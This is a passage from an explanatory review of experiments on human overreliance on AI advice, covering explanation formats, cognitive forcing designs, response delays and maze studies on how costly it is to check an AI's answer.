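Getting people to doubt the AI more can also make them reject good advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* summarises research on contrastive explanations, which set one answer against another, and reports that such explanations reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a similar trade-off with other measures, such as warnings, among 400 people who answered LSAT and estimation questions with advice from GPT-4o.

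### Why people agreed more often

Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations increased "blind trust". Their data show that people accepted more recommendations, but not that they did so blindly. No group saw an empty explanation, so the experiment cannot measure how much of the increase came from the mere presence of a reason.

The content of the explanations may have persuaded people. For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote arguments for wrong answers that were meant to sound as good as the arguments for right ones. A participant who read such an argument carefully and was convinced would give the same answer as one who only noticed that there was an argument. One participant reported weighing Marvin's reasons against their own understanding.

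When confidence was low, people agreed with the AI less when it gave two explanations than when it gave one. This is some evidence that content mattered, because if people simply trusted an AI more for giving reasons, two explanations should have raised agreement at least as much as one. But people may have taken the second explanation as a sign that the AI was unsure, without weighing both arguments. In that case, they would still have been relying on a heuristic cue, though a different one.

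In the review tasks, people may also have read the highlights instead of the whole review. Of the people who mentioned using explanations, 27% in the beer task and 32% in the book task said the highlights helped them read faster. If a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and the AI highlights only the praise, someone who reads only the highlights is responding to real content but misses the part that would have changed their mind. Bansal and colleagues raise this possibility, which would also explain why a second highlight for the other side reduced overreliance.

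Anchoring could have raised agreement in both groups, but it cannot explain why people agreed with the AI more when it gave explanations, since the confidence-only group saw the same recommendations. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that placing the AI's answer and highlights on the review itself made it almost impossible for people to form an independent view.

Some people reasonably relied on the AI because of its record. One participant in the beer task got several reviews wrong and then followed the AI every time. But the confidence-only group received the same feedback, so the AI's record doesn't explain the extra agreement either, unless people assumed from the start that an AI with explanations was more capable. Feedback should have weakened that assumption over the 50 reviews, but the published comparisons average over all of them, so they can't show whether it did.

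People may also have skipped checking the AI's reasoning because it took effort, particularly on the LSAT. Among people who mentioned using explanations, 17% in the review tasks used them to check the AI's reasoning, but only 2% did so on the LSAT. Daniel Weld, a co-author of the 2021 study, and Fok argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the answer. Highlighted praise shows what influenced the AI, but a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether it is positive.

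Accepting too much advice may not have been the main problem. Guo and colleagues applied their method to the LSAT results and found that people followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would, but that this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The ideal decision-maker is a demanding standard, since it knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right on each question. But the result suggests that making people more sceptical would not have helped much, and that they needed a better way to tell good advice from bad.

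### An attention test inside the explanation

An explanation's content can persuade people only if they take in some of it. Bansal and colleagues did not measure how long people looked at each explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) did measure this in an online experiment, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, and discovered by accident how little of an explanation people may read.

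The participants saw information about 15 university students, such as their grades and whether they had paid their fees, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision, and they received no feedback. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. One group saw no explanation. The others saw an explanation of which facts had influenced the AI, presented as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a text written by ChatGPT. The analysis includes 283 of the 300 people who completed this part of the study.

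In the second round of data collection, which tested the charts and texts, the researchers added a check for people who were not taking the task seriously. An instruction hidden in one explanation told participants to choose the wrong answer, against both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one.

The other results did not support the researchers' initial view that hardly anyone had taken part seriously. People's accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first answers to 72.3% on their final ones. Those who made the final decision in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, so quick answers were clearly not random clicks. Harder cases probably took longer, so this difference does not mean that thinking lowered accuracy.

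Spillner and colleagues say that they hid the test instruction too well. It appeared in the easiest case, and everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and then found that the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read further. Some people may also have read the instruction and refused to follow it because that meant giving an answer they knew was wrong. The 87% is therefore not an estimate of how many people ignore explanations in general.

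The timing data are better evidence of when people pay attention. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they took about 54% as long to make their final decision as when it disagreed. The table compares each explanation format with giving no explanation, using estimates from the researchers' statistical models. The odds of switching cover only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

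| Explanation | Time spent on the final decision | Odds of switching to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times |

More time does not necessarily mean more careful thought, because a text takes longer to read than a coloured table, even for someone who only skims it. One example text in the paper has about 270 words and would take roughly a minute to read in full, but half of all final decisions took less than six seconds. That text also contains some weak reasons. For example, it cites the unemployment rate when the student enrolled as a sign that he was likely to graduate.

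The estimates for switching are also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for text of about 2 to 22 times the odds. The comparison between formats is not entirely fair either, because the researchers collected the data in two rounds. The groups with highlights or no explanation used a scripted AI, while those with charts or texts used a working model. Differences between the rounds may account for part of the effect.

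Overall, people had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 48% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 34% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. With text explanations, this ability nearly disappeared among people with no experience of AI, who switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The figures for people with experience were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues did not test these differences between subgroups for significance.

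When people look less closely because the AI agrees with them, they save time and often do no harm, but it is a problem if they and the AI have made the same mistake. A flaw in the explanation may then be the only warning on the screen, and people are least likely to look for it.

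## Waiting, asking or answering first: the meal experiment

When an AI's advice is already on the screen, people can accept it within a second or two. Buçinca and colleagues tested whether an interface can make people think harder by adding a step to the decision. The task was to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photographed meal.

For each decision, participants chose an ingredient to take off the plate and then a replacement for it, each from a list of about ten. Some ingredients in the first list were not on the plate. Someone guessing at random would choose the right ingredient to remove 10% of the time and get both choices right 1% of the time. The only replacement counted as right was the one that best balanced carbohydrates saved against similarity in flavour. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of flavour molecules that two ingredients share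 by the number that occur in at least one of them.

The AI was simulated, and it picked out the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and proposed replacing the one with the second most, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. Participants could discover the error from the AI's list of recognised ingredients or just by noticing a large portion of rice.

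### Six versions of the interface

One version had no AI. Two others showed the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, as most explainable AI systems do. These two were identical except that one also gave the AI's confidence as a percentage when the AI was unsure.

The other three versions each contained a cognitive forcing function:

- In the on-demand design, people saw the recommendation and explanation only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to pay more attention to advice they had asked for. They also cited research showing that people can resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their own idea.
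- In the answer-first design, people made a decision alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answer. The researchers thought people would be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.
- In the wait design, people saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the advice appeared. The idea was that they would form their own hypothesis in the meantime and then check whether the explanation supported it.

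Each participant judged two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong about three of the other 12. The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $2.50 each. The best performer in each of three batches also got a $3 bonus, which is a weak incentive for anyone who doesn't expect to come first.

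The analysis covers 199 people. The researchers excluded 49 who, in more than 55% of the questions, had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate. The AI only proposed replacing things that were on the plate, so these people were not blindly following it. The researchers also excluded 12 people who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report.

### Fewer errors accepted, but no higher accuracy

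The table shows average results for the two ordinary designs and the three forcing designs. The people with no AI judged the same meals, so their results show how hard the meals were to judge without advice.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Meals where the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
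| Chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Got the full decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All meals** | | | |
| Found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got the full decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, 8% of the people who saw ordinary explanations found the right ingredient, compared with almost half of those working alone. The forcing designs closed a little less than half of this gap. People who used them followed the wrong advice less often and found the right ingredient more often, while the share who made some other mistake hardly changed.

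The result for the full decision is weaker. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs got the full decision right more often (9% against 3%), but the share who followed the AI's whole recommendation fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant difference. The claim that forcing reduced overreliance therefore depends on the result for which ingredient people chose to remove. That choice is probably the better measure of whether people noticed the AI's mistake, because the mistake was in that part of the decision. Someone who removed the rice but chose the second-best replacement had caught the error but still counted as wrong on the full decision.

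Over all the meals, people did no better with the forcing designs than with ordinary explanations. This is possible because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the meals. An improvement of 19 percentage points on those meals adds less than five points to the average, and a small loss on the other meals is enough to cancel it. The size of that loss follows from the averages in the table. If x is the accuracy on meals where the AI was right, then

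- ordinary explanations: 0.75x + 0.25 × 8% = 56%, so x = 72%
- forcing designs: 0.75x + 0.25 × 27% = 57%, so x = 67%

People using the forcing designs therefore seem to have turned down some good advice too. By this estimate, they were still better at telling good advice from bad. With ordinary explanations, people chose the AI's ingredient 72% of the time when it was right and 64% when it was wrong, a gap of 8 points. With forcing, they chose it 67% and 48% of the time, a gap of 19 points. The estimate is rough because the averages have standard errors of two to four points. The true drop on meals where the AI was right, estimated here at 5 points, could be close to zero or about twice as large.

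Whether forcing functions are worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If they always raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the AI was right, they would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would lower accuracy by almost four points. These figures are only illustrative, because people would probably behave differently with a better AI. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. They propose that a system predict those cases based partly on how uncertain the AI is.

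The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other on any measure, and neither did the two ordinary ones. But the number of decisions in the analysis implies that only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong recommendations. The experiment could easily have missed a fairly large difference between two designs, so it does not show that asking, answering first and waiting work equally well.

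### What people thought of the forcing designs

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. After each block, participants rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust this AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
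| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The ordinary and forcing designs differed significantly only in complexity. People trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. They found the task no harder with forcing, and preferred every kind of AI help to none.

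The evidence for a trade-off comes mostly from correlations between people's ratings and their results. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted or liked their system more did worse, and people who found the task difficult were more likely to choose the right ingredient. These correlations don't show that a design has to be unpopular to work. Someone inclined to trust AI will probably rate it highly and accept its mistakes, whichever design they use.

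People nonetheless mention the trade-off when they describe the experiment. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports, citing Buçinca, that participants disliked the interventions. It also quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate some friction but thinks users of consumer products will usually abandon a system that demands mental effort. The meal experiment could not test this, because its participants were paid to finish and had no other system to switch to.

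### Who benefited

A design that works by making people think might mostly help those who already enjoy thinking. To check for this, Buçinca and colleagues gave participants a four-item Need for Cognition questionnaire and split them into two groups at the median score. The table covers only the meals where the AI was wrong.

| | High group, ordinary | High group, forcing | Low group, ordinary | Low group, forcing |
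|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Got the full decision right | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient, and by similar amounts. On the full decision, only the high group improved significantly. The high group also followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient significantly less often, while the drop in the low group was not significant. Across all the meals, forcing did not significantly change either group's accuracy.

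Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions helped people with a high Need for Cognition more than people with a low one, and could widen the gap between them. The evidence for this is limited. They tested each group separately, and a significant effect in only one group does not show that the effects differ. On the full decision, the high group gained nine points and the low group three, but each average has a standard error of about two points, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

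With ordinary explanations, the people who enjoy thinking accepted the AI's wrong choice 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. This would be surprising if overreliance came only from a dislike of effort. But the others were not necessarily more sceptical. They chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for those who enjoy thinking, and were less accurate on the meals overall. Some may have chosen something other than the AI's wrong answer because they were answering carelessly or found the task too hard.

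People with a high Need for Cognition gained more from forcing but liked it less. Forcing lowered their average trust from 3.89 to 3.56 and their wish to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, and they found the forcing designs more complex. Among people with a low Need for Cognition, none of the ratings changed significantly, and average trust was 3.93 with both kinds of design. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest that people with a low Need for Cognition might accept stricter forcing functions and benefit from them.

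### Closer reading or less trust?

The forcing designs were meant to make people engage with the explanations. People who used them accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but the experiment did not measure whether they read the explanations more closely. They may simply have relied on the AI less.

Each design could have worked without anyone reading more. In the on-demand design, someone who never clicks the button never sees the wrong advice, so it can't mislead them. Someone who has already answered may be reluctant to change their answer. Someone who waits 30 seconds has time to look at the photograph and notice the rice, and may then pay little attention to what the AI says. All three designs give people a chance to think about the meal before the AI's answer can anchor their judgement.

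Forcing probably didn't just make people more distrustful of the AI in general. If it had made them ignore the AI on randomly chosen meals and decide those meals as they would have alone, they would have had to ignore it on about 46% of meals to raise their accuracy on the AI's errors from 8% to 27%. Overall accuracy would then have fallen from 56% to about 50%, because people working alone found the right ingredient in only 42% of all meals. It was actually 57%, so people seem to have ignored the AI mainly when it was wrong or when they could do well without it. The low group's ratings also suggest this, since these people found the right ingredient more often but reported the same level of trust.

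This still doesn't show that the explanations helped. People could be selective by keeping their own answer when they felt sure of it and following the AI when they didn't. Guo and colleagues mention that forcing functions might help people who know roughly how often the AI is right but aren't motivated to work out whether it is right in a particular case. Their method for separating the two problems requires the answer each person gave before seeing the advice, which only the answer-first design collects.

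The experiment also had no version that showed the AI's recommendation without an explanation. The fall from 49% to 8% therefore reflects the combined harm of the wrong advice and its explanation, and we cannot tell how much the explanation added. It would also have been useful to test a forcing step followed by a recommendation alone. If that had reduced overreliance just as much, the explanations would have contributed nothing to the improvement.

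Jessica Hullman, one of Guo's co-authors, argued for such a comparison in a 2022 discussion on a statistics blog. She admitted that results on forcing functions tend to disappoint her, because just interrupting people seems too easy. But she thought the effect of an interruption was a useful baseline, since it estimates how much people improve just by paying attention. Researchers could then check whether a new type of explanation helps more than an interruption does. Otherwise they may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the interruption.

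Hullman also expects the harder cases to be those where people reason deliberately but from mistaken beliefs or intuitions. Interrupting them may not help much. In the meal experiment, paying attention was often enough because the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph. Someone checking a legal argument or a medical diagnosis may think hard and still miss the error. Later experiments on forcing in medicine and AI-assisted writing have had mixed results.

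*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) points out that Buçinca and colleagues only hypothesised that answering first makes people engage with the AI's information. It tests this hypothesis by measuring whether people learn from that information. Another approach is to show people the explanation without a recommendation, so they have to work out the answer themselves.

Some evidence suggests that people who answer first take in what the explanation says. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people answered first and then read why the AI's choice was better than their own. They accepted wrong recommendations about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation straight away. The paper suggests that a direct argument against a person's choice may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering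 first. If this is right, making people read more closely can increase overreliance when the explanation for a wrong answer is persuasive.

Buçinca and colleagues' results are also a reason to be cautious about experiments in which people must predict what an AI will say. This task makes people study the explanation, so it may act as a strong forcing function. Explanations that seem helpful in these experiments may help much less when someone is making a decision and can ignore them.

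### Earlier evidence on answering first

Green and Chen had already tested the answer-first design in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Participants estimated either the risk that a borrower would fail to repay a loan or the risk that a criminal defendant would be arrested again or miss a court date before trial. They judged 40 cases on a scale from 0% to 100%, and earned more the closer their estimates were to what had happened. Some saw a computer model's estimate with each case, while others gave their own estimate first, then saw the model's and revised theirs.

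When people answer first, it is possible to calculate how far each person moves towards the AI:

influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates the risk at 30%, sees the model's estimate of 60%, and settles on 40%. The model's influence is one third, because the person moved 10 of the 30 percentage points toward its estimate. People who saw the model's estimate immediately gave no first answer, so Green and Chen used the average estimate of a separate group without the model instead. The measure shows how much the AI changed a person's estimate, but not whether the change was an improvement.

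According to Buçinca and colleagues, people in this experiment made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing the recommendation. But no version of the interface made people good at judging their own accuracy or the model's, and people did not adjust their reliance to the model's performance. The evidence that answering first helps is also inconsistent, since the study of rearrest predictions by Fogliato and others found no clear difference in accuracy.

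### What a slow answer tells people

Buçinca and colleagues based the wait design on research into slow algorithms by Joon Sung Park and others. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) describes online and in-person experiments in which people made simple visual judgements with advice from an algorithm. When the algorithm responded more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants often said they used the wait to think about the task and to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

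A general loss of trust can't easily explain this result, because slowness made people rely more on the good algorithms. But telling a good algorithm from a bad one is a different skill from spotting an occasional error by a usually accurate one. People can judge whether an algorithm is good by forming an overall impression from many answers, the habit Buçinca and colleagues wanted to interrupt.

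A delay can also affect how good people think an answer is, even if they don't use the time to think. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, report seven studies with 1,928 people. In one, participants imagined they were university admissions officers and received predictions of students' success from either a colleague or an algorithm. They rated the algorithm's predictions as slightly less accurate when they came "after a long pause" than when they came "straight away". The effect was the opposite for the colleague's predictions. People took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but they thought prediction was easy for an algorithm and gave it no credit for the effort.

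A 30-second wait could therefore have reduced overreliance by making the AI look less competent, but this explanation doesn't fit the meal experiment very well. Participants saw a message that the AI was processing an image, and Efendić and colleagues give image recognition as an example of a task that is easy for people but hard for algorithms. On their account, a long wait should make people think better of an AI doing something hard.

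Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) found such an effect with chatbots. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, they asked 240 people to do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start its answer. People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, although some who waited longer became frustrated or doubted that it was reliable. The delay did not change how they used the chatbot, for example how many prompts they wrote. So a wait meant to make people more critical may instead become another heuristic cue in the AI's favour.

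Outside the laboratory, a slower answer does not seem to make people rate the AI more highly. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. In 324,029 conversations, answers that appeared more slowly because the companies running the models were busy did not win noticeably more votes. But when the site showed a stored answer all at once, it won 29% of the votes that had a clear winner, compared with 57% when visitors watched the same text being written. Visitors who watched it being written were also less likely to call it incorrect.

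Each time the wait for the first answers doubled, visitors also became 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question, an effect that the votes did not capture. Chen and colleagues studied accidental delays, and people might be more patient with a pause whose purpose they understand. But visitors to a website can leave whenever they like, while the paid participants in the meal experiment had little reason to leave.

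## Mazes and explanations that are cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that skimming explanations is a choice rather than a fixed habit. They think people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. Designers who use cognitive forcing assume instead that people skim unless something stops them. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, designers can reduce overreliance without interrupting anyone, by making the check easier or a right answer more valuable.

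### What a check is worth

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answers raises a person's chance of being right to 95%, and a right answer pays 10 cents. Checking is then worth 1.5 cents, because it adds 15 percentage points to the chance of earning 10 cents. In general, it pays to check when

(accuracy with checking − accuracy without checking) × value of a right answer > cost of checking

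This verification cost is mostly time and effort. To someone earning $12 an hour, the basic rate in the maze studies below, 1.5 cents is worth 4.5 seconds. That person should check the answer if it takes three seconds, but accept it without checking if it would take a minute.

So people have less reason to check a better AI. If the AI is right 98% of the time and checking raises this to 99%, the check is worth only 0.1 cents. Sensible people may then accept most of the AI's few mistakes. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. They argue that an unsure person should accept the AI's answer, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

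An explanation gives people more reason to check an AI's answer if it makes checking quicker or more reliable. Vasconcelos and colleagues think the explanations in earlier experiments did too little of either. For example, judging an argument for an answer on the law-school test takes about as much effort as answering the question.

### The maze task

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of a maze's four possible exits they could reach from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit. In most of the studies it was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. In some versions the AI also showed its route. When it was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could see the mistake.

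The easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Participants practised with feedback, then took a test without it. In the first study, people with hard mazes solved 15 in the test, including three with wrong recommendations. The others solved 30 easy and medium mazes, including six with wrong recommendations.

Mazes suit this kind of experiment because researchers can make the task longer without requiring new knowledge, and can make the same route easier or harder to check by changing how they present it. Four exits also help, since someone who guesses will choose the AI's wrong exit only 25% of the time.

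### Harder mazes

The first study had 340 participants. Half saw only the AI's recommendation, and the other half also saw its route as a coloured line through the maze. The table gives approximate overreliance rates for a typical participant, calculated from the statistical models in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this study.

| Maze | Recommendation alone | With highlighted route |
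|---|---|---|
| Easy | under 1% | under 1% |
| Medium | 20% | 9% |
| Hard | 67% | 27% |

The difference is statistically reliable only for hard mazes, where the highlighted route cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of 5.7 (95% interval 2.4 to 16). The route also raised accuracy across all the hard mazes, so it did more than make people suspicious of the AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues say the result for easy mazes replicates earlier findings that explanations don't reduce overreliance. The comparison is weak. Overreliance was common in the earlier experiments, but people hardly ever accepted a wrong answer on an easy maze, so there was almost no overreliance for an explanation to reduce.

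Effort may not be the only reason people accepted so many wrong answers on the hard mazes. The researchers kept a medium or hard maze only if at least one of six people had failed to solve it in a preliminary test. Some participants may therefore have tried to check the recommendation and got lost, rather than deciding that checking wasn't worth the effort. A highlighted route would help in either case.

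People with a high Need for Cognition should find checking less of a burden, so an explanation that makes checking easier should help them less. This pattern appeared in an exploratory analysis of the medium mazes but not in the planned analysis of the hard mazes.

### Explanations that are harder or easier to use

In the second study, the researchers gave 170 more people the AI's route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the coloured line, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. On both medium and hard mazes, their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about five times as high as with the coloured line. This is good evidence that effort matters, because the recommendations and the routes were the same.

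People with written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. This counts against the idea that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that an answer is right, at least in this setting, because the written directions should then have raised acceptance. But during practice, participants had already seen the AI explain an answer and learned that the answer was wrong. The researchers had also removed features that might raise trust, such as a name for the AI. People using an ordinary product might give more credit to an explanation they hadn't read.

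In the third study, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how far overreliance could fall on hard mazes. In one new version, the highlighted route stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it continued past the wall in blue. The table compares these with the versions from the first two studies.

| Explanation on hard mazes | People | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 67% |
| Written directions | 85 | about 65% |
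| Highlighted route | 85 | 27% |
| Route that stops at the wall | 16 | about 7% |
| Route that turns blue at the wall | 15 | 0% |

The researchers observed the 0% directly and estimated the other rates with statistical models. The last two groups are very small. The true rate for the route that stops at the wall could be from about 1% to 35%. If 18% of people would sometimes accept a wrong answer despite the blue line, a group of 15 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The researchers also recruited the groups at different times, so they did not assign people at random to all five versions.

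Still, the result suggests that people reject an AI's answer when they can see at once that it is wrong. It is weaker evidence about what ordinary explanations can achieve, because the researchers knew where each route went wrong and used the blue line to mark the spot. A real system that could detect a wall in its route would presumably look for another route.

### Higher pay

In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the test and 50 cents in the other, in random order. The higher bonus cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of 2.5 (95% interval 1.5 to 4.3). For example, a change of this size would lower an overreliance rate of 60% to 37%.

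Half of these participants also saw the highlighted route, and their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about one-twelfth those of the other half. Making the check easier seems to have had a larger effect than multiplying the bonus by 50. Everyone experienced both bonuses, which may have made the difference in pay more noticeable than it would be in a job with a single rate.

The effect goes in the direction the cost-benefit account predicts, but the calculated payoffs don't match how people behaved. If checking raises accuracy from 80% to 95%, it is worth 0.15 cents with the lower bonus and 7.5 cents with the higher one. At $12 an hour, that justifies about half a second of checking for the lower bonus and 22 seconds for the higher. In the first three studies, right answers earned nothing extra, so by this calculation nobody should have checked, but many people evidently did. A few said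 they enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do the job properly. Such motives are part of the value of a right answer but are hard to measure, so the account is better at predicting whether overreliance will rise or fall than by how much.

### The price of an explanation

If explanations save people effort, people should be willing to pay for them. In the fifth study, 76 people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation too. The offer for the version with an explanation started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices. The researchers measured how much each person valued the explanation by the number of credits they were finally willing to give up for it.

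Half of the participants gave up about 27 credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes and 10 on easy ones. The other half worked only on medium mazes, and gave up about 25 credits for a highlighted route but only 7 for written directions. On medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so the second group valued the highlighted route at about 2.5 cents and the directions at less than one cent.

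These estimates are rough. Under the published formula for changing the offer, someone who chose the explanation every time would end up giving 67 credits, even if they were willing to give 90, so the measure probably understates how much some people valued the explanations.

Even so, the fifth study helps address a weakness in the cost-benefit account, which is that researchers can call an explanation easy to check after finding that it worked. In this study, people put a higher price on the explanations that had reduced overreliance most in the other studies. Timing how long people take to check each explanation would be a more direct test.

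### Two studies that failed

Before trying mazes, the researchers ran two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia articles with help from an AI, using either one paragraph or five. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. Neither study showed signs of the expected effects, and the researchers stopped both before reaching the planned number of participants.

The researchers suggest that five paragraphs were hardly more work than one because people could skim for key words. In the second of these studies, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the long text and no explanation said they had skimmed or searched it. The suggestion is plausible, but it means that the researchers misjudged the effort involved and then moved to a task that suited their account better. A designer who wants to predict whether an explanation will help also has to judge that effort in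 advance, which is difficult.

### When people can verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can verify the answer. They illustrate this by comparing mazes to a class of mathematical problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a way out of a large maze may mean searching all of it, but checking a given route takes only as long as following it. The explanation doesn't have to reflect how the AI found the answer, because a route the AI worked out afterwards would be just as useful for checking.

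Fok and Weld support this view with a list of 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, which include two from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they did, but the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The five successes involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers, and these tasks may differ from predicting crime or illness in more ways than whether people can verify the answer.

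An explanation can help even if it doesn't allow a complete check. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the route through a maze would make the check easy enough to be useful. In a related test, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance, but less than full ones did.

Fok and Weld expect a different result if the maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. A route to one exit shows that people can reach it, but not that the other exits are further away. They think that showing the shortest route to each exit would solve the problem. This seems too optimistic, because people could see that each route was possible but not that it was the shortest, so the explanation would still look sound if the AI had missed a shortcut.

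Even in the original task, a bad route doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, since there may be another way to reach it. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this complication by always pairing right answers with valid routes and wrong answers with invalid ones. Outside the lab, an AI can be right for a bad reason. People who notice the bad reason may reject the right answer, and if they don't reject it, they still have to solve the problem themselves.

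### Why most decisions are not like mazes

Most experiments on AI advice use tasks where the explanation lists or highlights the features that influenced the AI. Fok and Weld say that such explanations rarely let people verify the AI's answer. For example, an AI can cite a defendant's age and criminal record and still be wrong about whether that person will be arrested again, and nobody can check the prediction when the decision is made. An explanation sometimes helps people notice an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but it doesn't help when the AI makes a mistake for a credible reason.

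Medical and legal work includes both kinds of check. A lawyer can quickly confirm that a case cited by an AI exists, but has to read it and compare the facts to know whether it supports the argument. A radiologist may be able to confirm a fracture by looking at the spot the AI marks, but has nothing to look at when the AI forecasts how a patient will respond to a drug. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. This is a sensible way to save effort, because someone has to validate the tool only once, but it doesn't help a doctor recognise the cases in which a generally good tool is wrong.

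In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says few ways of explaining an AI's answer are much easier to check than the task is to do. She suggests researchers may need to invent new ones.

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite of the maze results. The researchers asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw which words had influenced it. These explanations made people less likely to agree with wrong suggestions when the decision was easy, but not when it was hard.

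The two experiments use different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes a long time to solve but has one clear answer. A hard biography is no longer than an easy one, but could plausibly describe someone in more than one profession. Zhang and colleagues measured this by how much people disagreed when they worked without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share who chose the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

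The 0.2 is there because the most common of five answers always gets at least a fifth of the responses. If everyone chooses the same profession, the difficulty is 0, and if 60% do, it is 0.5.

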